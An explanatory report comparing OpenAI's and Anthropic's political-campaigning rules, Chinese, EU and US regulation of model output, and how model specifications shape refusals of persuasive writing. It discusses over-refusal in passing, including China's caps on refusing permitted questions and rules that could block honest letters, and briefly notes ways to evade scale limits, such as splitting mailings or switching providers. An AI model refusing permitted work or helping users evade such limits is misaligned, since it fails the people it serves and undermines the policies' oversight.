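OpenAI's usage policy has one line on the subject, which bans "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilisation here means discouraging people from voting. The company's help article on campaigning defines political campaigning much more narrowly, as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that argues, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Without this definition, the ban would seem to stop ChatGPT from helping a candidate with a speech. A charity that emails thousands of people about whaling is not campaigning in this sense, though it may be lobbying, which the article does not define.

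OpenAI prohibits using its services to write campaign messages at scale, automate a campaign's outreach, choose which people should get which message, run a campaign chatbot for the public, or connect campaign messages to another company's distribution tools. These limits apply to every user, including a supporter with no link to the campaign. OpenAI's article makes no exception for messages that are true or openly sponsored. The ban on messages for individuals or segments applies "even if a human reviews them before they are sent".

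OpenAI still allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for internal memos, briefings, event planning, research summaries, compliance work and data analysis. It also allows help with speeches, scripts, talking points and slogans that a person will deliver. So a campaign may ask which issues tenants raised most often in a survey, but not which tenants to write to about rent.

OpenAI's March 2023 policy barred people from generating campaign materials in high volumes, aiming them at particular demographic groups and building campaign chatbots. In January 2024, at the start of a year with elections in dozens of countries, the company said it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and would not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more. It also banned chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates.

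OpenAI enforced these rules within days. Dean.Bot was a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman who was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. The start-up Delphi built it with OpenAI's technology for We Deserve Better, a political action committee that two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs had founded to support Phillips. Visitors saw a notice that they were talking to an AI and not to the candidate. Shortly before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, and Delphi took the bot down. OpenAI told *The Washington Post* that the developer had knowingly broken its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating someone without consent.

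The notice on Dean.Bot weakened the case for calling it deceptive, but the ban on campaigning applied regardless. OpenAI's present rules still prohibit a campaign chatbot that interacts with the public, even if it identifies itself as software and the candidate has approved every answer.

OpenAI has stated its campaigning rule in the same single line since at least 3 October 2025. The help article adds detail, and OpenAI's main concerns there are volume, targeting and chatbots, as they were in 2023.

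OpenAI has a separate rule for the advertisements that it began showing in ChatGPT in 2026. It does not accept political advertisements there, regardless of who wrote them or how few people would see them. A candidate can therefore prepare a speech with ChatGPT, within the limits that the usage policy sets on campaign material, but cannot buy an advertisement in it. Being stricter about advertising makes sense because OpenAI would otherwise take money from one candidate while ChatGPT answered voters' questions about all of them.

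### How Anthropic came to draw it at deception

Anthropic started with a wider ban than OpenAI's and has narrowed it twice. In September 2023 it listed "political advocacy or lobbying" and targeted campaigns to influence elections and referendums among its prohibited business uses, so the ban did not apply to a private person writing a letter.

Anthropic's policy that took effect on 6 June 2024 merged its rules for businesses and individuals, and forbade everyone to promote or advocate for a particular "candidate, party, issue or position". This included asking for votes, money or public support. A further clause on lobbying covered attempts to influence officials, and campaigns to sway public opinion on particular laws or policies. Taken literally, the policy prevented someone from having Claude tidy up a letter to a councillor about a bus route, even if the letter was true, signed and the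 only one sent.

Anthropic presented this as a clarification in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), writing that it had "consistently prohibited" lobbying and campaigning and was now defining them more clearly. It gave the same reason in a note added in May 2024 to *Preparing for global elections in 2024*. This description is fair for businesses, but private users were now under a ban that had not previously applied to them.

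Anthropic also predicted in the election post that 2024 would bring uses of AI that developers had not anticipated, which may explain why it was so cautious. Ahead of the American elections that November, Anthropic (2024) repeated that nobody could use Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue, to run a targeted political campaign, or to solicit votes or contributions.

In August 2025, Anthropic said it had chosen a blanket ban because the risks of AI-generated content to democratic processes were unknown. It still called those risks prominent, but after complaints about blocked political writing, it narrowed the ban, from 15 September, to deception, disruption and voter targeting. The new policy allowed lobbying if the material contained no fabricated information. It still barred "systematic vote solicitation" that could undermine the integrity of an election, but gave campaigns no way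 to distinguish this from ordinary canvassing.

In the same post, Anthropic described the activity it still prohibited as "misleading or invasive". It needed "invasive" to justify its rule on targeting. If a campaign knows that a voter rents a flat and sends them a signed, accurate email about rents, it deceives nobody. The objection to such an email has to be about privacy or the power that personal data gives the sender.

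In November 2026, Anthropic dropped its rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as Rijo found. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for software teams, also reports that the blanket ban on personalised appeals to voters has ended, and names campaign tools among the products affected. Anthropic announced the change under the heading "Refocusing our elections section". It said that it had refined its political restrictions in every version of the policy so that people could use its models appropriately, and that this change was part of that work. The complaint it had accepted a year earlier also applies to targeting, because a rule against messages based on voters' data can stop a candidate from writing to farmers about farming.

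The elections section of the current policy has five clauses. Anthropic forbids the following:

- automated calls or messages at scale, to voters or officials, that conceal their artificial origin
- content, accounts or systems that falsely appear to come from a real candidate, campaign, election authority or news outlet
- false or misleading political information, including about parties and policies
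- disruption of voting, counting or certification
- attempts to keep people from voting through deception or intimidation.

Most of these prohibitions concern deception, but intimidation and disruption don't require it. For example, a gang that truthfully announced it would be waiting outside a polling station would also break the rules.

Other parts of the policy also still place some limits on voter targeting. Anthropic prohibits collecting private information without permission, such as health data or contact details that are not public, and using biometric data to infer people's political opinions. It also prohibits tracking people's online activities without their consent, including by analysing data that somebody has already collected. A campaign is unlikely to break these rules by sorting its mailing list by postcode, but having Claude search voters' old social media posts to find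 out what worries each of them might well count as tracking, though the policy does not mention this case.

The current policy adds that its prohibitions do not categorically exclude any industry or line of business. Political consultants and lobbying firms can therefore use Claude if they are honest about what they are doing. In 2023, Anthropic listed their work among its prohibited business uses.

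### Five requests under the two policies

The table applies both companies' current rules to five requests.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen's letter against a transit tax | Probably allowed; unclear if it goes to an official | Allowed unless misleading |
| A candidate's speech | Allowed | Allowed unless misleading |
| 5,000 emails adapted to voter groups and reviewed by staff | Prohibited | Probably allowed; unclear whether they must mention AI |
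| 200 truthful comments under invented names | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| An openly signed foreign-ministry editorial | Unclear; depends on its subject and audience | Allowed unless misleading |

Suppose a resident wants help writing a letter to the local newspaper against a sales tax that would pay for a new tram line. If the tax is on the ballot, the letter opposes a ballot measure, but a single letter is not scaled messaging. OpenAI's list of permitted uses mentions speeches, scripts and talking points but not letters. A letter that its author signs and sends seems close enough to these.

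The answer is less certain if the city council will decide on the tax and the resident writes to a councillor. In ordinary English that is lobbying, which OpenAI bans without defining it. The wording doesn't exempt citizens who write to their representatives, though the company can hardly intend to stop them.

Publishing the argument online raises a different doubt. OpenAI includes "posts, comments" among its examples of prohibited campaign content but does not say how many count as scaled. One post about the tax is surely acceptable, but ten versions for ten neighbourhood groups might not be, because OpenAI tells campaigns to ask whether they are adapting messages at scale, and the same rules apply to the resident.

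Anthropic no longer has a rule against promoting an issue or contacting an official, so with Claude the number of posts matters much less. The letter only has to avoid being misleading. If it says the tax will cost each household $400 a year, based on the opponents' highest estimate, Anthropic could treat this as misleading information about a policy or as a normal way to argue about taxes.

OpenAI's article explicitly allows the candidate's speech, but staff may not then ask ChatGPT to turn it into thirty posts for thirty kinds of voter. Anthropic allows both the speech and the posts, subject to its ban on misleading political information. Almost every campaign speech leaves something out, which could make it misleading. Jesse Helms's 1990 advertisement about racial quotas would be a good test of the ban because, by Ross's account, it contained no strictly false sentence.

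The companies disagree about campaign emails. Suppose a candidate for a state legislature wants to email 5,000 people, with separate versions for tenants, parents, pensioners and shopkeepers. OpenAI lists both campaign emails and segmented messages as prohibited examples, even if the campaign checks each email before sending it. The campaign could have ChatGPT prepare talking points on housing for a person to deliver, and a volunteer could then write the tenants' email from scratch. OpenAI does not say how much the volunteer's wording would have to differ from ChatGPT's.

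Anthropic's June 2024 policy would have prohibited the same emails because they promote a candidate. Under the September 2025 version, the result depended on whether sorting people into four broad groups counted as targeting based on individual data. The current policy has no such clause, but it bans automated messages to voters at scale if they "conceal their artificial origin". Emails that staff have read and approved may not count as automated, and an email that does not mention AI may not conceal anything. The policy requires disclosure for consumer-facing chatbots but has no similar rule for emails, which suggests that the emails need not mention AI. A cautious campaign would still say that it had used AI. It would also check where its addresses came from, since Anthropic's rules on spam and private contact details still apply.

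The 200 comments under invented names are an easy case. Every comment is true, but together they misrepresent how many people are speaking. OpenAI explicitly prohibits fake comments and astroturfing, and Anthropic prohibits fake personas that mislead people about how widely a view is held.

The result changes if 200 real supporters each want help with a comment they will sign. Each of them could probably use either company's model on their own. If the campaign builds a tool that drafts the comments for them, OpenAI would probably regard it as a workflow for scaled messaging. Anthropic's objection to fake personas would not apply, because the supporters are real. But if the comments were for a public consultation, Anthropic would have to decide whether a supporter who clicks "send" on a draft has sent an automated message to an official.

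Suppose that Canada's foreign ministry asks an AI model for an editorial against a timber tariff, to run in an American newspaper under the ministry's name. Jowett and O'Donnell would call this white propaganda if it belonged to a systematic effort. The editorial is not campaigning under OpenAI's definition, because a tariff is not a candidate, party or ballot measure. It might be lobbying, because members of Congress read newspapers. If the ministry added a sentence urging readers to vote against the senator who proposed the tariff, OpenAI could call it foreign election interference, another term that its article on campaigning does not define.

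Anthropic has no rule against foreign governments arguing openly, so it would allow an accurate editorial signed by a government ministry. The ministry would still have to obey the law, including any national limits on foreign involvement in elections, because Anthropic prohibits illegal activity. It would also need to be in a country where Anthropic offers its services.

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably treat Dean.Bot differently today. OpenAI would prohibit it as a public-facing campaign chatbot. Anthropic requires such a bot to disclose that it is an AI, which Dean.Bot did, and bans systems that falsely appear to speak for a real candidate. A bot that also disclosed which committee had paid for it, and that Phillips had not approved its answers, would have a good chance of complying with Anthropic's policy.

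### What a scale rule costs honest campaigns

OpenAI's rule is the same for every campaign, but it limits poorly funded campaigns much more than others. In a county board race between a candidate who can afford a consultancy and one who has only two volunteers, neither may use ChatGPT to write 5,000 emails. The richer candidate can pay people to write them, so the rule mainly affects the candidate who can't.

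As part of its defence, OpenAI argues that AI can take over much of a campaign's research, planning and paperwork, so that people can "spend more time in communities, hearing from voters". Two volunteers would save hours on compliance forms, but they still couldn't visit 5,000 homes in the weeks before an election. For a small campaign, email may be the only affordable way to reach most voters.

The main defence is that the limits give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". OpenAI gave a somewhat different reason in January 2024, when it said it did not yet know how persuasive personalised messages from its tools could be. Researchers have since run experiments on persuasiveness, but society's readiness is harder to measure. OpenAI has not said what would show that people have adapted or when it will review the rule, so the temporary restriction could last indefinitely.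 The argument for delay is still reasonable, because relaxing a rule later is much easier than undoing an election.

OpenAI could make a stronger argument than the one about time. People have always been able to write a persuasive letter, but before language models very few could write thousands in an afternoon, each for a different reader. A rule about scale restricts this new ability and leaves ordinary political writing alone. It also lets a reviewer act on a mass mailing without deciding whether its claims about taxes or crime are true, which lowers the risk that the company's politics will affect the decision.

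This advantage depends on knowing what "scaled" means, and OpenAI has not published a number. A campaign with forty volunteers who each want a slightly different post cannot tell from the article whether it is breaking the rules. A fixed limit would help the campaign, but it would also help people evade the rule, since they could split a mailing of 5,000 into batches just below the limit or spread it over several accounts.

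The rule also applies only to OpenAI's own services. When reporters asked about Dean.Bot, the committee behind it said it had asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source models, which no company could have switched off. A campaign that OpenAI turns away can now take the same honest mailing to Anthropic. OpenAI's restriction can still keep its own products out of mass campaigning, but it will slow the use of AI for mass campaigning overall only if other developers adopt similar rules.

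### What a deception rule allows

Anthropic's rule has the opposite problem. Suppose a candidate for governor has Claude write a separate email to each of two million voters, all of whom agreed to receive messages. Tenants read about the candidate's rent plan and drivers read about road repairs, but none of the emails mention the hospital closures that will pay for both. Every email is accurate and carries the campaign's name.

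If the candidate promised drivers a wider road and promised cyclists that it would stay as it was, one of the messages would be false and Anthropic could act. Selective emphasis is much harder to prohibit. Anthropic's ban on misleading political information might cover the failure to mention hospitals, but a reviewer looking at one email would see only a true statement about rent. Opponents can hear a speech and answer it, but they may never see most of two million private messages.

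Defenders of the rule can reply that canvassers have always talked about rent to tenants and roads to drivers, and that voters can also learn about the hospital closures from debates and the press. They can add that a ban on accurate, signed messages would treat persuasion itself as the harm, which would be a strange position in an election. These replies are convincing for a mailing of ordinary size, but less so if the messages are so numerous and well tailored that public debate cannot keep up with them. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

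Anthropic's defence, given in 2025, is that it wants to make room for legitimate political discourse. This fully justifies letting the resident write about the tram tax. It gives less support to allowing the emails from the candidate for governor, because at the time Anthropic counted personalised targeting among the things to prohibit. Its rules on privacy and tracking still cover data that a campaign obtained improperly, but they don't cover a campaign that obtained its data properly and uses it to choose a different set of true statements for each voter.

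The clause on automated messages suggests a possible compromise, in which a company allows campaign messages at scale as long as each one discloses that AI wrote it. The candidate with two volunteers could then send the 5,000 emails. Recipients would know that AI wrote them, but a tenant would not learn from the label what the same campaign had written to landlords.

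## What do governments require AI models to refuse or allow?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed what they allow by rewriting a policy, and they can do so again, but only within the law. Governments now have their own rules on what models may write. The rules covered here differ in what they regulate, and none relies on a definition of propaganda. China's regulators look at the content of a model's answers. The European Union looks mainly at the technique behind a message and at who pays for it. The United States government wants political neutrality in the models it buys, while the First Amendment makes it hard for American states to ban deceptive political speech.

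### China's question banks and pass marks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold core socialist values and bar them from generating content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a safety assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and set no scores for models to meet. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a legal commentary, treats the technical requirements as supporting documents that make the Measures more specific and practical.

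The scores come from those technical requirements. A government standards committee issued the technical document TC260-003 in February 2024 (in English, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) replaced it on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the new standard.

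The standard lists 31 risks. It classes eight as violations of socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, harm to the "national image" and "false and harmful information". Nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

To test a model against these risks, a provider builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The largest bank requires 2,000 questions and tests whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. It must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

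The other two banks test refusals. The first contains questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. The second contains questions that it should answer, including at least 20 each on China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". For example, the first might include a request for a leaflet demanding Tibetan independence, and the second might include a question about how the National People's Congress elects the president.

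| Test | Minimum bank size | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% clean in each check |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

With the smallest permitted samples, a model needs 900 clean answers in each check of 1,000. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. A cautious model that gives 960 clean answers in both checks and refuses 298 forbidden questions would still fail if it refused 21 permitted ones (7 per cent), as would a model that refused everything.

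Developers have to aim above the pass marks because the samples are small. If a model's true refusal rate on forbidden questions were exactly 95 per cent, it would pass a test of 300 randomly chosen questions about 57 times in 100. At 97 per cent, it would pass about 98 times in 100.

The pass marks differ in status. The main text of the standard requires 90 per cent of answers to be clean. It also requires the model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal and unhealthy content, and to answer all others. The 95 and 5 per cent figures and the bank sizes are in an appendix "for reference", so a provider could argue that it may test refusals in another way. But a company seeking approval would be unwise to ignore the figures, because under the appendix a model that misses any of them is non-compliant, and the standard exists partly to support the filing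 process.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, questions how far China can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely. In its translation of the 2024 draft, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, CSET judged that the draft mainly targeted content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The final question banks give some support to this view, because the 14 commercial, personal and reliability risks get fewer questions in the largest bank and need not appear in the refusal bank.

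The limit on refusals requires a model to answer most questions about the political system, but an answer that harms the national image counts against it in the largest test. The easiest way to pass both tests is to answer in terms the government approves of. Praise for the government, fake accounts and hidden sponsors are not among the 31 risks, so a model could pass while writing large amounts of what Lasswell would have called propaganda.

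The standard covers public services, including models that run on a phone, where a keyword filter must check the output. It does not apply to a model's downloadable files abroad, so DeepSeek can offer a filtered chatbot in China and release the underlying model under a licence with no content rules.

### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some practices outright. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". This is the closest any of these laws comes to the idea that propaganda bypasses reason. But the technique alone does not break the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the Commission's guidelines, lists the conditions that must all hold:

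- Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.
- There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

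Unlike most of Google's rules on deception, this ban does not depend on intent, because the effect is enough.

The condition about harm excludes most political persuasion from the ban. The guidelines treat emotional appeals as lawful persuasion if they are transparent and accurate, so the two million tailored emails from the candidate for governor are very unlikely to break the ban. If a chatbot falsely tells voters that their polling station has closed and they stay at home, it has deceived them and changed what they do. But the guidelines describe harm as physical, psychological or financial, and a lost vote does not fit easily into any of these. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that political profiling could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm. However, it also notes that unlabelled deepfakes on matters of public interest could fall under the ban.

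The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of the bans because a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

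The Commission also expects developers to build reasonable safeguards into general-purpose chatbots and to exclude banned uses in their contracts. This may explain why Anthropic's rule on manipulative products is worded so similarly to the Act. The ban also applies to developers of free and open-source systems.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. The code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, among large populations or important decision-makers. It goes further than the ban in that a developer would have to consider what its model could do to public opinion even if no one had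 yet suffered the kind of harm the ban requires. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act requires all developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code doesn't list any requests that models must refuse.

### Political advertising and foreign interference in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) mainly concerns sponsors. It defines political advertising as preparing or spreading a message, normally for pay, through in-house work or as part of a campaign, if the message meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that it comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or is made on that actor's behalf, and is not purely private or commercial. The second is that it is both likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of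 laws and regulations.

This definition is broader than OpenAI's definition of campaigning because it covers attempts to influence legislation and has no minimum scale. But it leaves out political opinions that people express in a personal capacity. A resident's own letter against a tram tax is not political advertising in the EU, and neither is a newspaper's editorial unless a third party pays for it.

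The trade association's sponsorship would be easier to judge under the regulation than under Anthropic's policy. If the association paid a European newspaper to publish the professor's article against a proposed law, the newspaper would have to label it as a political advertisement and name the sponsor. An acknowledgement on the last page of a linked study would not be enough. The regulation would not stop the article from being one-sided or misleading, because it leaves the content of advertisements to other laws.

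In the last three months before an election or referendum, advertising firms may sell political advertising services for it only to sponsors who declare that they are EU citizens, foreign residents who can vote in it, or EU organisations without foreign owners or controllers. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to target political advertisements online. A party that writes and sends its own emails must follow the targeting rules but not the labelling rules for advertising services.

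It is unclear whether an AI company becomes an advertising provider when a party uses its model to write an advertisement. The regulation covers the preparation of advertisements but exempts "purely ancillary" services, and gives computer services as a possible example. However, it describes ancillary services as having no direct influence on an advertisement's content, which is hard to claim for a model that wrote the whole text. AI companies have a better argument that they fall outside the regulation's definition of a service, because they sell a general writing tool rather than political advertising, and the party decides what to do with the text.

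The EU's diplomatic service uses a separate working definition of foreign information manipulation and interference. It means a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour that threatens, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and may come from states, other groups or their proxies. As with coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the messages don't have to be false. Analysts and diplomats use the definition as a guide, and it doesn't require a model to refuse anything. It would cover fifty fake accounts run by a foreign ministry, but normally not an editorial the ministry openly signed.

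### What the EU has delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. The amendments postponed deadlines for high-risk systems, eased terms for some businesses and added bans, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They did not roll back any rules already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. The table shows where the rules that affect political persuasion stood in early December 2026.

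| Rule | What matters most | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | Technique and significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| Duties for the most capable models | Risks to society, including large-scale manipulation | Apply since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
| Political advertising regulation | Sponsor, payment and purpose | Applies in full since October 2025 |
| Labels for AI content | Whether AI made or altered it | Apply since August 2026 |
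| Duties for high-risk systems | Intended use | Delayed until December 2027 |
| Foreign information manipulation | Coordinated, manipulative behaviour | Working definition, not a law |

The delay matters for politics because the Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote. A campaign chatbot built to persuade voters could fall into this category, but a tool that only plans a canvasser's route would not. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, document how the systems work and provide for human oversight. These duties begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

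*Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, stresses that the labelling duties were not delayed. Developers must add machine-readable marks to AI output, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Deepfakes must also be disclosed.

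Private users are mostly exempt. But heise online's *AI Transparency* reported that the draft guidelines of May 2026 would require them to label AI content that can influence political opinion if they share it on social platforms. The European Commission approved the final text, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), that July.

### Neutrality in American government contracts

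The United States has no federal list of political requests that every AI model must refuse or answer, but the federal government sets conditions for the models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires these models to be truthful when people ask for factual information or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The models must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the models' answers.

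The neutrality principle does not require models to refuse advocacy. It has an exception for judgements that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user", so a federal employee can ask for the best case for a carbon tax and receive a one-sided essay. The principle limits slant that the developer introduces, for example by training the model to favour the tax when an employee asks only how it works.

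In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. His guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), required them to include both principles in new contracts for language models and, where practicable, to add them to existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. In May 2026, the Department of Energy covered the requirements in a letter on its own purchasing, *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

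Agencies must at least ask sellers for the model's usage policy, a summary of its design and testing, guidance for users, and a way to report biased or untruthful answers. They may also ask for the results of political bias tests, the instructions developers give the model, and the types of output its filters block. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

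Unlike the Chinese standard, the American guidance has no pass mark. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the guidance does not prohibit any particular model and mainly requires sellers to provide information. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a serious weakness because a company can choose political questions on which its model performs well. A government-run test would be harder to game, but it would let officials decide what a neutral answer looks like. The executive order shows the danger, since it demands neutrality while singling out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology.

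The order applies only to the government's own purchases, so a company could sell agencies one version of a model and offer the public another. Crowell & Moring expects a wider effect because the federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services.

### The First Amendment and election deepfakes

American states have tried to regulate political content more directly. In September 2024 California banned the malicious distribution of certain "materially deceptive" election content in the 120 days before an election. The ban covered, for example, a fabricated video likely to damage a candidate's reputation. The law allowed parody only with a label. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an imitation of her voice, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

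Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October and ruled against it again in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes could harm elections, but held that California had restricted too much protected speech when narrower measures were available. The labelling rule was also a problem for Kohls, because a label of the required size would have filled the screen.

One federal trial judge's ruling does not settle the law nationwide, and narrower bans may survive. In 2018 the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. States can therefore ban a false closing time for a polling station much more easily than a fake speech by a candidate.

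The *Kohls* case concerned people who distribute content, and did not decide whether a state could require AI models to refuse to make it. The First Amendment does not stop a private company from making its own model refuse, so Anthropic can prohibit a fake video that appears to come from a real candidate without meeting the standard that California failed to meet. Much of the practical protection against such videos in the United States therefore depends on company policies.

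### One question under different laws

A user might ask a chatbot whether China is a democracy. In China, this could easily be in the bank of questions that a model must answer, because the bank has to cover the political system. A blunt "no" might count as harming the national image, so a provider has good reason to train the model to say yes and describe the official theory of "whole-process people's democracy". If the provider sold the same model to an American agency, that training could violate the ban on building in ideological judgements, because the user asked a neutral question and didn't ask for the Chinese government's view. The provider could try to rely on the ban's exception by clearly disclosing the slant to users.

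A question about how many civilians the Chinese army killed in Beijing in June 1989 reverses the problem. The Chinese standard does not mention the event, but a cautious provider would probably treat the question as a threat to social stability and have the model refuse. The American principles call for a truthful answer that acknowledges the uncertainty about the death toll. An agency could reasonably conclude that a model that withholds well-known history is not putting historical accuracy first, even though a refusal contains no false statement. The EU rules described here neither require nor prohibit an answer to either question.

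The EU is stricter about some requests that involve money. Suppose Canada's trade ministry has a model write an accurate newspaper advertisement urging Germans to vote for parties that support a trade agreement. If the ministry tries to place it two months before a German election, the newspaper is not allowed to sell it the space, even if the advertisement names its sponsor. A German voter could post the same words without payment as a personal opinion. The model's developer therefore could not tell from the text alone which use was lawful.

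A company that sells in several markets can give the same model different instructions and filters in each. Under Vought's guidance, American agencies may ask a developer for details of any changes it made to comply with a foreign government's regulations.

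## How are models trained to refuse or to help with persuasive writing?

Developers add such instructions and filters to a model they have already trained to accept some requests and decline others. They cannot simply train it on the usage policy, because the policy binds customers, who know what they plan to do with a text, while the model usually has only one conversation to go on. If the candidate for the state legislature opens a new chat for each group of voters, the model gets four separate requests for an email, with nothing to show that the emails will go to 5,000 people. It also cannot verify a user's claim to be a student.

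In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI accepts that a model rarely has information about a user's intent or what happens to a text afterwards. Developers therefore write a second document, a behaviour specification, which describes how the model itself should act. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

### OpenAI's rule on political manipulation

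The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and the context of a conversation alone can override them.

The edition that OpenAI (2025) published that October has a root rule against producing content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". The model may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the party or subject, as long as the text does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further updates in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to this rule, though both updates included small edits that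 OpenAI did not describe.

In the Spec's examples, the model should write a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice. It should decline to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and instead offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him. It should also decline to write posts that stir anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Britain by dwelling on their money worries.

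Although the rule is about manipulation, one of the requests it forbids is for a letter "targeted at 32-year-old Black men" supporting abortion bans. That request doesn't call for lies, fear or trickery, so the Spec in effect treats the choice of audience as evidence of manipulation. This matches OpenAI's policy against segmented campaign messages, but if the model counts parents as a demographic group, it would also refuse to help a youth club write honestly to teenagers' parents about a vote on its funding.

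The rule applies even to people who ask to be persuaded. In another example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is interested in AI, plans to vote for Candidate X and wants the model to change his mind. The model should give him information on AI policy and on issues that matter to parents, along with the general case for Candidate Y. It should not build an argument around his life, because anyone could then get a tailored message by posing as its target. An honest voter loses a little from this, but he still hears the arguments against his choice.

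An exception in the Spec that matters more for propaganda lets a model translate, paraphrase or correct restricted content that users supply themselves. OpenAI classes targeted political manipulation as restricted content, so a campaign that has written its own letter playing on young men's fears could have ChatGPT fix the grammar or translate it into Spanish. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text and that other tools can do the same work. This reasoning is sensible for a moderator who needs to understand a foreign post, but less convincing for a foreign ministry whose staff write poor English, because fluent English may be what its fake accounts need.

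OpenAI separately makes objectivity the model's default, which users can override only with an explicit instruction. Someone who asks for a one-sided essay can therefore get one, as under the American government's purchasing rules. The model must not pursue an agenda of its own or refuse a request unless the Model Spec or another instruction with enough authority requires it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes the aim as letting people explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions".

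The word "propaganda" appears in the Spec in examples about violent extremism. The model must not write a pamphlet to recruit for the Islamic State, even with a disclaimer. It may explain how such pamphlets work, and it may quote an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s to show why its language is harmful, if it clearly labels the quotation.

### What Claude's constitution says

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic mostly gives reasons and asks Claude to use judgement. It reserves fixed prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as help with biological weapons, and persuasive writing is not one of them.

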